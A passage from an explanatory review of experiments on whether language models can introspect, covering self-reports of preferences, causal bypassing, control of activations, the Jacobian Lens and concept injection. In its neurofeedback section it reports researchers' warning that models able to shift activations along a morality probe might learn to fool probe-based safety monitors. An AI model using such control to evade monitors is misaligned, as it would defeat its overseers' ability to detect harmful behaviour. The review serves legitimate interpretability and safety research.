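| Existing preferences: after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

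A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. The researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. After this training, the reports accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

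Practice also improved reports about choices for 100 new characters, such as a cereal for Jean Valjean, where the models had learned no special preferences. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than the answers for particular characters. But these results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than those for random weights, because a model could use common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to report its weights. An outside model might guess many of those weights the same way.

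Plunkett and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to describe themselves correctly. The model would then report a stored fact about Macbeth's taste, as it might report any other fact about him. The models also made no written choice in the conversations where they reported their weights, so an accurate report does not show that a model was monitoring a decision as it made it.

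### Accurate reports by another route

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, the experimenter's action may have produced the new state and the new report separately, without the state causing the report.

For example, training a model to take risks may also cause it to store the fact that it takes risks. It would then still describe itself as a risk-taker even if it stopped taking risks. Similarly, a hint planted in the prompt may change the model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, even if the mention doesn't depend on the hint's effect on the answer.

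Morris and Plunkett argue that the distinction matters most in unfamiliar situations. Training cannot give a model a correct self-description for every situation, but a report that depends on the state it describes could stay accurate when that state changes in new ways.

To rule out a bypass, an experimenter needs an intervention that changes the state and could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state. In the Macbeth case, a researcher would find the information that the model uses to weigh ceiling height when it chooses, and reverse its effect from 80 to −80 without changing anything else. If the model then reported −80, its report would depend on the information behind its choices, but if it still reported 80, it would be relying on a separate record. This experiment is difficult because editing a model rarely affects only one thing.

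Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, took a step towards this with open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the choices of 100 characters and tested it at intervals. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended decision weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had received no training in reporting, and its reports became accurate later than its choices did.

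Between these two points, the information about preferences seems to have moved to earlier layers. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the information is available early enough for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. In a test that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

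The researchers then asked whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character, using the 1,000-step version as the starting point for one model and the 3,000-step version for the other. Both models chose well, but only the one with the later starting point reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. This produced two lists of numbers, c and r, which they compared:

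similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the trained effect appeared in the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of that effect.

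These results make a wholly separate record less likely in the accurate group as a whole. They are weaker evidence about any single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a mechanism unconnected to its choices. The two groups also had different starting points, which might account for some of the difference. Even if the same stored information supplies both the choice and the report, the model may be consulting its stored preferences without observing how it decides.

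Interventions are much cleaner when the reported state is a single number inside the network. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its neurons was at a given word. Its reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one during a run and asked again.

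The reports often did not follow the new value. They sometimes did for neurons in early layers near the end of the text, with correlations as high as 0.86, but they were no better than chance for neurons in late layers at earlier words. A neuron's activity normally depends on the text, so the model could estimate it from other activations that reflect the same text, without using the neuron itself. When the researchers included overwritten values in training, the reports followed the neuron much more closely.

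## Models asked to read or control their own activations

In a simpler experiment that requires no self-report, a researcher tells a model to think about a concept while it writes an unrelated sentence, then checks whether the concept appears in the model's activations.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence to copy and a word to think about as they wrote it, such as "aquariums". In a second version of the prompt, he told them not to think about the word. He took a direction for each word from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that word. At every token of the copied sentence, he measured the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. He used directions for other words as a baseline.

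Every model tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, represented a word above baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word, but in most models it stayed above baseline. The gap between the two conditions was typically larger in less capable models, so the ability to control the representation does not simply grow with general capability.

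The models differed most in their final layers, where they finalize their prediction of the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline in these layers, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to write the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had fallen back to baseline, so it had practically no effect on the text.

A promised reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") worked about as well as an instruction. But the gap between positive and negative wording shrank or vanished when the prompt merely mentioned the word, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", so positive wording alone does not explain the effect.

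Lindsey suggests that attention already carries earlier words forward to later positions, and that the instruction marks some of them as worth more attention. This mechanism may have developed to handle requests to write about a topic. It would not need to check whether a marked word had become active, and Lindsey acknowledges that such control may not require introspective awareness.

The models were also not asked whether they had succeeded. If a model had written "I was thinking about aquariums", it could have been repeating the instruction. To test such a claim, a researcher would have to compare trials in which the same instruction produced strong and weak representations, and check whether the model's reports differed accordingly.

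Other models respond to these instructions too. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues in which almost every model could make a named concept easier to detect in its activations. When told not to think about the concept, the models made it only as hard to detect as when the prompt didn't mention it.

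### Labels computed from activations

Lindsey's prompts named the concept, but in a harder version of the task, the model has to work out what the researchers are measuring. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts *neurofeedback*, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. For example, people may look at pictures of spiders while trying to lower a displayed fear score computed from their brain activity.

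For language models, labelled examples replaced the display:

1. The researchers chose a direction, v, in the activations of one layer.
2. They ran the model on a sentence and averaged its activations over the sentence's tokens to get h.
3. They computed the score h · v and turned it into a label, 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one.
4. They did this for many sentences and put the sentences and labels into a conversation, without explaining the labels.
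5. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, or to shift its activations towards a label they specified.

The sentences described moral and immoral acts in the first person. One direction came from a probe trained to tell the two kinds apart. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary, ranked from most variation to least. Most of the components had no clear meaning.

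Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels more accurately when given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones, but remained well below the theoretical maximum. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their activations have.

They tested control in two ways. In *explicit control*, the model wrote a new sentence to match a label. In *implicit control*, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed it. They measured the effect as

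d = (mean score when imitating label 1 − mean score when imitating label 0) / standard deviation of the scores

With either method, models could raise or lower their scores as requested, most strongly along the moral direction. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in the early layers. Both kinds of control were generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push the moral score beyond its usual range. A probe for morality resembles the probes that developers might use to detect harmful behaviour, so Li and colleagues warn that models might learn to fool such monitors.

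The model's control was not very precise. Examples labelled by a high-ranking component were usually less effective at shifting that component than examples labelled by other directions. If the model had identified the target direction among its activations and acted on it, we would expect the examples labelled by that component to be more effective.

### Predicting the labels from the words alone

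If most sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, a model can learn the rule by reading them, as a person could. Singh and colleagues tested whether this could explain the successful predictions, using Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

They first trained the probe on randomly shuffled moral labels. The probe still gave every sentence a definite label, which a model could in principle predict perfectly by reading the right direction in its activations. But the labels no longer had anything to do with morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

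This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' view that models can monitor only some directions, since an arbitrary direction may not be one of them. The second control used directions that the models did seem able to report. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. They averaged the embeddings over the sentence, so the probes had information about which words appeared but not about their order or context. The probes matched or beat the models' own predictions for the first principal component, and the results for other components were similar.

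A match means that the models' success is not evidence of privileged access, though it does not prove that they relied on the words alone.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used a similar task to test whether models monitor their beliefs. They told models something false, such as that the BBC names New York as France's capital, and then asked what the capital was. They call Paris and New York competing beliefs, meaning representations that arise in the model in response to the question.

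To measure the strength of each belief, they took the activations from every layer and step of the model's reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. An activation counted towards Paris if the model then wrote about Paris in at least one of several attempts:

dominance of Paris = (number of activations that produce "Paris") / (number of layers × number of steps)

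Amplifying one belief changed the final answer in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, so these representations affect behaviour. For the monitoring test, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into three levels and gave the models 30 examples to learn from. The models often predicted the level well above chance.

Singh and colleagues repeated the prediction task with probes that received only the embeddings of two names. One probe received the subject and the false answer (France and New York), and the other received the correct and false answers (Paris and New York). Neither probe received the question or any sign that the prompt contained a false claim.

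| Dominance level to predict | Model's own prediction | Probe: subject and false answer | Probe: both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, correct answer | 46 per cent | 50 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54 per cent | 55 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | 48 per cent | 57 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42 per cent | 50 per cent | 48 per cent |

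The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because they could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30, so it is still unclear whether a model could learn the pattern from so few names. The levels evidently depend a good deal on which names appear. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because of how common the names are, since models recall well-known facts more reliably and respond differently to text that contradicts them.

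Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the false answer. The models then predicted a higher level for that answer and a lower one for the correct answer, which the researchers took as causal evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating the levels from the names would shift its predictions in the same way, because the intervention changes how the model represents those names.

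### Control through ordinary writing

The same problem affects the control experiments. A model that has read examples of kind acts with label 1 and is told to imitate label 1 can write about another kind act. Its activations then move along the moral direction because the sentence is about kindness, so the model has controlled its activations only by choosing what to write.

Supplying the sentence may not rule this out. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model may still be preparing to write a kind sentence when the researchers' sentence replaces it, and the activations may reflect that plan. Lindsey makes the same objection and accepts that it partly applies to his own experiment. He tried to reduce the problem by telling the models they didn't have to write about the word.

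Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples and told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score from 0 to 100. They did not tell the models what the score measured. It came from a hidden probe, which measured sentiment in one set of tests. The score was higher for positive activations in one condition, higher for negative activations in another, and random in a third. If the models could control the measured state, the probe readings in the first two conditions should have diverged. In the middle layer, the sentiment reading rose in all three conditions.

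In 45 of 120 comparisons, the final readings in the first two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction. All these effects were small, and 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment tests. Half of the 120 comparisons used the model's own classification of the sentence, for example as positive or negative, instead of the probe. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control, but do not claim that models lack the ability.

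Baldelli and colleagues separated the model that writes the sentences from the model whose activations determine the score. Each of five models wrote for itself and for the other four over 20 turns, trying to raise or lower a score that it saw after each sentence. The researchers used 42 different scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. From the pairs of different models, they estimated

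expected effect = average effect + skill of the writer + responsiveness of the reader

If a model could use its own activations to choose sentences, its effect on its own scores should exceed this estimate. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. However, they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly more than expected. Apparently, a competent writer can learn from the feedback which sentences move the score, even when the score has no obvious meaning.

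A further experiment with ten models kept the sentence fixed. For each model, the researchers compared sessions with real scores against sessions with random ones, then calculated

control = change when told to raise the score − change when told to lower it

For seven models, the result stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The other three showed more control after 30 turns: Gemma-4-31B reached 0.4 points, Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1, and Qwen3.5-27B had the highest result, at 1.8. The choice of sentence cannot explain these differences, so they are better evidence of control than the much larger effects in the writing experiment. Baldelli and colleagues do not know how the differences arise, and they cannot rule out that random scores affect a model differently under the two instructions.

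### The Jacobian Lens

The principal components that Li and colleagues used had no names, so a model could have said little about them even if it could detect them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that a model can readily put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and developed a method called the *Jacobian Lens*.

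Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the activations at one layer. The change spreads through the later layers and makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that concept at the moment. The researchers therefore averaged the sensitivities over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

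J = average of (change in final-layer activations / small change in this layer's activations)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer activations into token probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words the activation would tend to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts.

In this method, each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. These directions are so numerous that together they could describate almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as everything that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation.

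### What the model can report

In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly, and Claude answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

The swap shows that the J-space can determine a report, but other parts of the activations might do so equally well. The researchers therefore recorded Claude's activations as it was about to talk about each concept and split them into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part at equal strength.

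| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88 per cent |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 per cent |
| Remainder of the concept | 5 per cent |

When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the effect of the remainder fell to zero. The results were similar for concepts injected into the model's activations.

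Some of this result follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The answer "Rugby" also resembles Lindsey's example of a model stimulated to write "love". The model's report is grounded, but the swap makes the word "Rugby" more likely whether or not the model represents that it was thinking of rugby.

Another test shows more clearly that information can guide a model's text without being ready for the model to report. Claude read the same short passage after one of two questions. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words at any point in the passage. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" was among the top words at three positions. Claude used the grammatical information in both cases, but the word "adjective" entered the J-space only with the second question.

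The researchers also repeated the instructed-thought experiment with the lens. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word was "orange" at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared first and "seven" at later layers, though neither number appeared in the text.

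The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore a concept sometimes made it appear, though less often than telling the model to think about it. Just mentioning the concept could have nearly as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it, which fits Lindsey's suggestion that attention carries earlier words forward anyway.

The lens also showed words such as "thoughts" and "imagine" during the citrus task, and "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought it was told to suppress. These words may indicate that the model represents its own imagining or failure, which would be closer to the second-order representation that Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. Alternatively, they may be associations with the instruction, and their appearance alone does not show that the model uses them to monitor anything.

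Suppressing the J-space left much of the model's behaviour intact. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, Claude still interacted normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues write more cautiously that the model struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

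The "global workspace" in their title comes from a neuroscience theory in which many separate brain processes work in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when a shared workspace broadcasts it to them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several functions of such a workspace but only part of its structure. For instance, signals in the brain loop back to earlier processes, while the broadcast in Claude happens within one forward pass.

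*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and that the research was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review than to an independent replication.

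*J-Space*, an explanatory article from Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. It concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

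## Models that report a concept injected into their activations

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside Claude, and the model named a different sport, but they did not ask whether it had noticed the change. Lindsey asked this kind of question in an experiment that several other teams have since repeated on open models.

### Injecting a concept

To get a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words:

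v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these requests share, such as asking for an explanation, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. He made a vector like this for each of 50 randomly chosen words.

*Concept injection* means steering a model with such a vector at one layer while the model does something else. In Claude Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well.

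The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and lasted throughout the reply. In control trials, Claude received the same text but no injection. These trials are essential because, without them, a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection.

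A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, say that Claude had noticed an injected thought, and only then name the right concept.

It matters whether the model reports the injection before or after writing the injected word, because an injection also makes the model more likely to write that word. In one reply, Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then identified amphitheaters as the injected thought. It could have worked this out by reading its own sentence, so the reply fails the internality criterion. If Claude reports an injected thought in its opening words, it has not yet written anything from which it could infer one.

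### How often Claude succeeded

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey observed no false positives in 100 control trials with the released Claude models. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent, far below the 20 per cent success rate.

Most injections went unreported or produced a bad report. Claude sometimes denied detecting a thought even though the injected concept clearly influenced its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At higher strengths, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

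Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger than the usual concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Claude reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Successful replies often added details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". The experiment can confirm that Claude detected and named the concept, but not that anything in its activations corresponds to these added details.

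A model injected with the concept "bread" might also claim to detect a thought because this gives it a chance to write about bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials, even though it could have written about the injected concept without claiming to detect it.

The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that Claude had noticed the concept.

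### Disowning a word

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts. He showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote Claude's answer himself (a technique called *prefilling*), using a random word such as "bread". He then asked Claude whether it had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

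Claude could have reached this verdict by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" was an odd answer. It could also have used its activations from before the answer, which would show whether it had been preparing to say "bread". To test which it used, Lindsey injected "bread" while Claude read the original sentence. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but Claude accepted the word as its own more often, and it made up a reason for having chosen it.

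Injecting an unrelated word controlled for the general effects of an injection. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer did not have a similar effect, so Claude's verdict depends partly on activations from before the answer. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in other Claude models.

When the injection works, Claude's report is grounded, because it depends on the earlier activations, but false, because Claude did not choose the word. A researcher can produce this false report by exploiting the same dependence that normally helps the model recognise its own words.

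It is less clear that those activations represent an intention. Injecting "bread" might make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the answer looks sensible in hindsight. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence word for word, so the injection had not overwritten the text, but it may still have changed Claude's sense of the topic.

This experiment worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. The layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no such effect, so Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

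### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured each ability separately in two very large open models, using 821 concepts.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought, at the best layer | 53.9 per cent | 31.7 per cent |
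| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9 per cent | 12.9 per cent |
| False positives in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages leave out garbled and irrelevant replies, which were common at high strengths. With so few control trials, the true false-positive rate could be several per cent.

When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it.

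On this view, a model names the concept correctly because the injection keeps pushing it to write the word. In a test of this explanation, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept far less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. The timing of the guesses also fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for one early injection layer and about 43 for a somewhat later one.

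They also replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the injected word. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and the detection rate by up to 11.4. Neither model reported an injected thought in control trials, even though an unexplained "Bread" in its earlier turn could have led it to report one.

These results show that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept, but they don't rule out that some information about the concept reaches the report. A model with only a faint indication of the concept might still default to "apple", and in layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept.

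Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls for a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. A yes at those layers is poor evidence that a model is reporting its own state, so they concentrated on layers where the question about Qwen itself produced clearly more yeses.

Even there, Qwen gave some absurd answers. At one layer and strength, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so a general readiness to say yes explains only part of the effect.

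A model's denial that a concept was injected can also be misleading. In trials where the models answered "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials. Later layers reversed this preference before the model answered.

### An obsession created by the prompt

Singh and colleagues questioned whether a model that reports an injection is detecting the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, the model is in an unusual state whenever its activations are altered, so a report of an injection is correct even if the model can detect only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the researchers leave its activations alone.

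| Trial | Researcher altered the activations | Model is in an unusual state |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Obsession in the prompt | No | Probably |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. They detected a fair number of injections and very rarely reported one in control trials. But both also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed.

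This mistake is partly excusable, since the models could choose only between an injected thought and no disturbance. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, reporting that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama's answers were then close to chance, and it chose "injection" disproportionately often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the original test but failed the extended one. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way because nobody outside Anthropic can alter the activations of the versions Lindsey used.

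They conclude that general sensitivity to anything irregular could explain success in the original test. This doesn't show that the models lack access to their internal states. A person may notice a headache without knowing whether wine or the weather caused it. Singh and colleagues similarly concede that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

### A rule that prints "my activations were altered"

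Knowing the source of a change would not be enough either, according to Singh and colleagues. They require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. They illustrate the requirement with the threshold rule described earlier, which computes the overall size of the activations,

|h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + …)

and prints its message if this is too large.

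Suppose the activations normally have a size of 10 and the threshold is 15. A researcher adds a vector of size 20 at right angles to them. The new size is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4, so the rule prints its message. The message is accurate, depends on the state, and is not based on earlier output. But the rule only compares two numbers and has no representation of an altered state as such.

Programmers similarly distinguish an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, from one with *reflection*, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The improved sorting program had a simple form of reflection because it looked up the name of its running routine before printing it. Every language model uses its activations, for example to judge whether a film review is positive, but that alone isn't introspection. The question is whether the model also represents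 those activations as its own states.

The argument is only that accurate reports cannot rule out a threshold rule, not that language models use one. Singh and colleagues want tests in which a simple detector and a genuine monitor would behave differently. They also want evidence from inside the model, such as a monitoring process that researchers can disrupt separately from the process it monitors.

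Lindsey's fourth criterion is easier to satisfy than this suggests, because the representation need capture only one property of the state, such as a thought being unusual in its context. A general anomaly detector could therefore meet the criterion if the model represents the anomaly as a property of its own thought.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the process behind the reports in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey was a co-author, so the work is not fully independent of his. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At their main setting, the model detected about 39 per cent of injections with no false positives.

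They first tested whether the model detects some concept vectors more often just because they point in a direction that makes it say yes. If so, swapping the vectors' component in that direction between easily detected and rarely detected concepts should swap their detection rates. The swap lowered detection of the first group from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent and raised that of the second from 8.8 to 34.2 per cent. Swapping everything *except* that component had similar effects, so the direction explains only part of the difference.

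A second test used the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. If the model relied on a single direction, at most one of these could push it towards reporting an injection. The model reported an injection with both in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts.

The researchers then looked for the features involved using transcoders, the kind of interpretable replacement that underlies attribution graphs, and found two groups of features.

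*Evidence carriers* are features found mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects (a geology feature responds to "granite", for example), while others respond to interjections or informal phrases. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.

*Gate features* occur in later layers and promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress them, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to report an injection.

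Several interventions support this account:

- When the researchers returned the gates to their activity from an uninjected run, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.
- When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials.
- When they disabled the evidence carriers, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled.

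The first result is partly due to the selection method, because the researchers chose the gates for promoting "No". But features chosen the same way for promoting "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, so selection alone does not explain the result.

The circuit also helps to explain why a model can detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. Some evidence carriers contain information about the concept, but the gates combine evidence from many sources into a single tendency to say yes or no. To test naming separately, the researchers made the model begin its reply by claiming to detect a thought. Returning the gates to their uninjected activity then reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so most of the information about the concept must reach the model's answer without passing through the gates.

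According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett regard injection detection as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. The circuit supports this view because it contains a route from the altered activations to the report. However, many detectors that together switch off a default answer could still be a more elaborate version of the threshold rule. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that simulated introspection is difficult to distinguish from genuine introspection.

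### What post-training adds

Post-training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. Lindsey found that Claude models without post-training often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none of these models did better than chance overall. Macar and colleagues found the same in Gemma. Before post-training, it reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of control trials and in about 40 per cent of injection trials. The main gate feature also responded much more weakly to injections than it did after post-training.

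To find which training stage produces the ability, the researchers tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. The ability first appeared after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, did not produce it. They then retrained the fine-tuned version in several ways.

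| Further training of the fine-tuned model | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO on shuffled data | +0.6 points |
| Imitation of the better replies only | −13.5 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

A negative number means the model claimed to detect thoughts more often without an injection than with one. The effect of DPO seems to depend on comparing better and worse replies, because imitating the better ones was not enough. The subject of the training data mattered little. The researchers do not know why DPO has this effect.

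Post-training can also hide the ability, because models learn to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, the detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while the false positive rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Researchers can train models directly to detect injections.

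### Finding the injected position

Yes-or-no questions can be misleading if an injection makes a model more likely to say yes in general. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Victor Godet in which injections made another model more likely to say yes to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. The increase was about as large as for the question about injected thoughts. Godet later found that the model could still do better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer.

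Jiahong Zou and colleagues used a task of this kind in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They listed ten labeled words and either injected a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word, or answer "none" if no word was affected. The visible text was identical in both cases.

The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of the eleven allowed answers scored highest at the first output position. Because the model did not write a reply, it had no text of its own to infer the injected concept from, and no AI judge had to interpret an ambiguous answer. A general shift towards yes might make the model less likely to answer "none", but it would not help the model choose the correct word from the other ten.

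They tested three fairly small models, using digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. The table gives the average over these six versions, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 per cent (44.5–65.3) | 89.4 per cent (73.3–96.7) |
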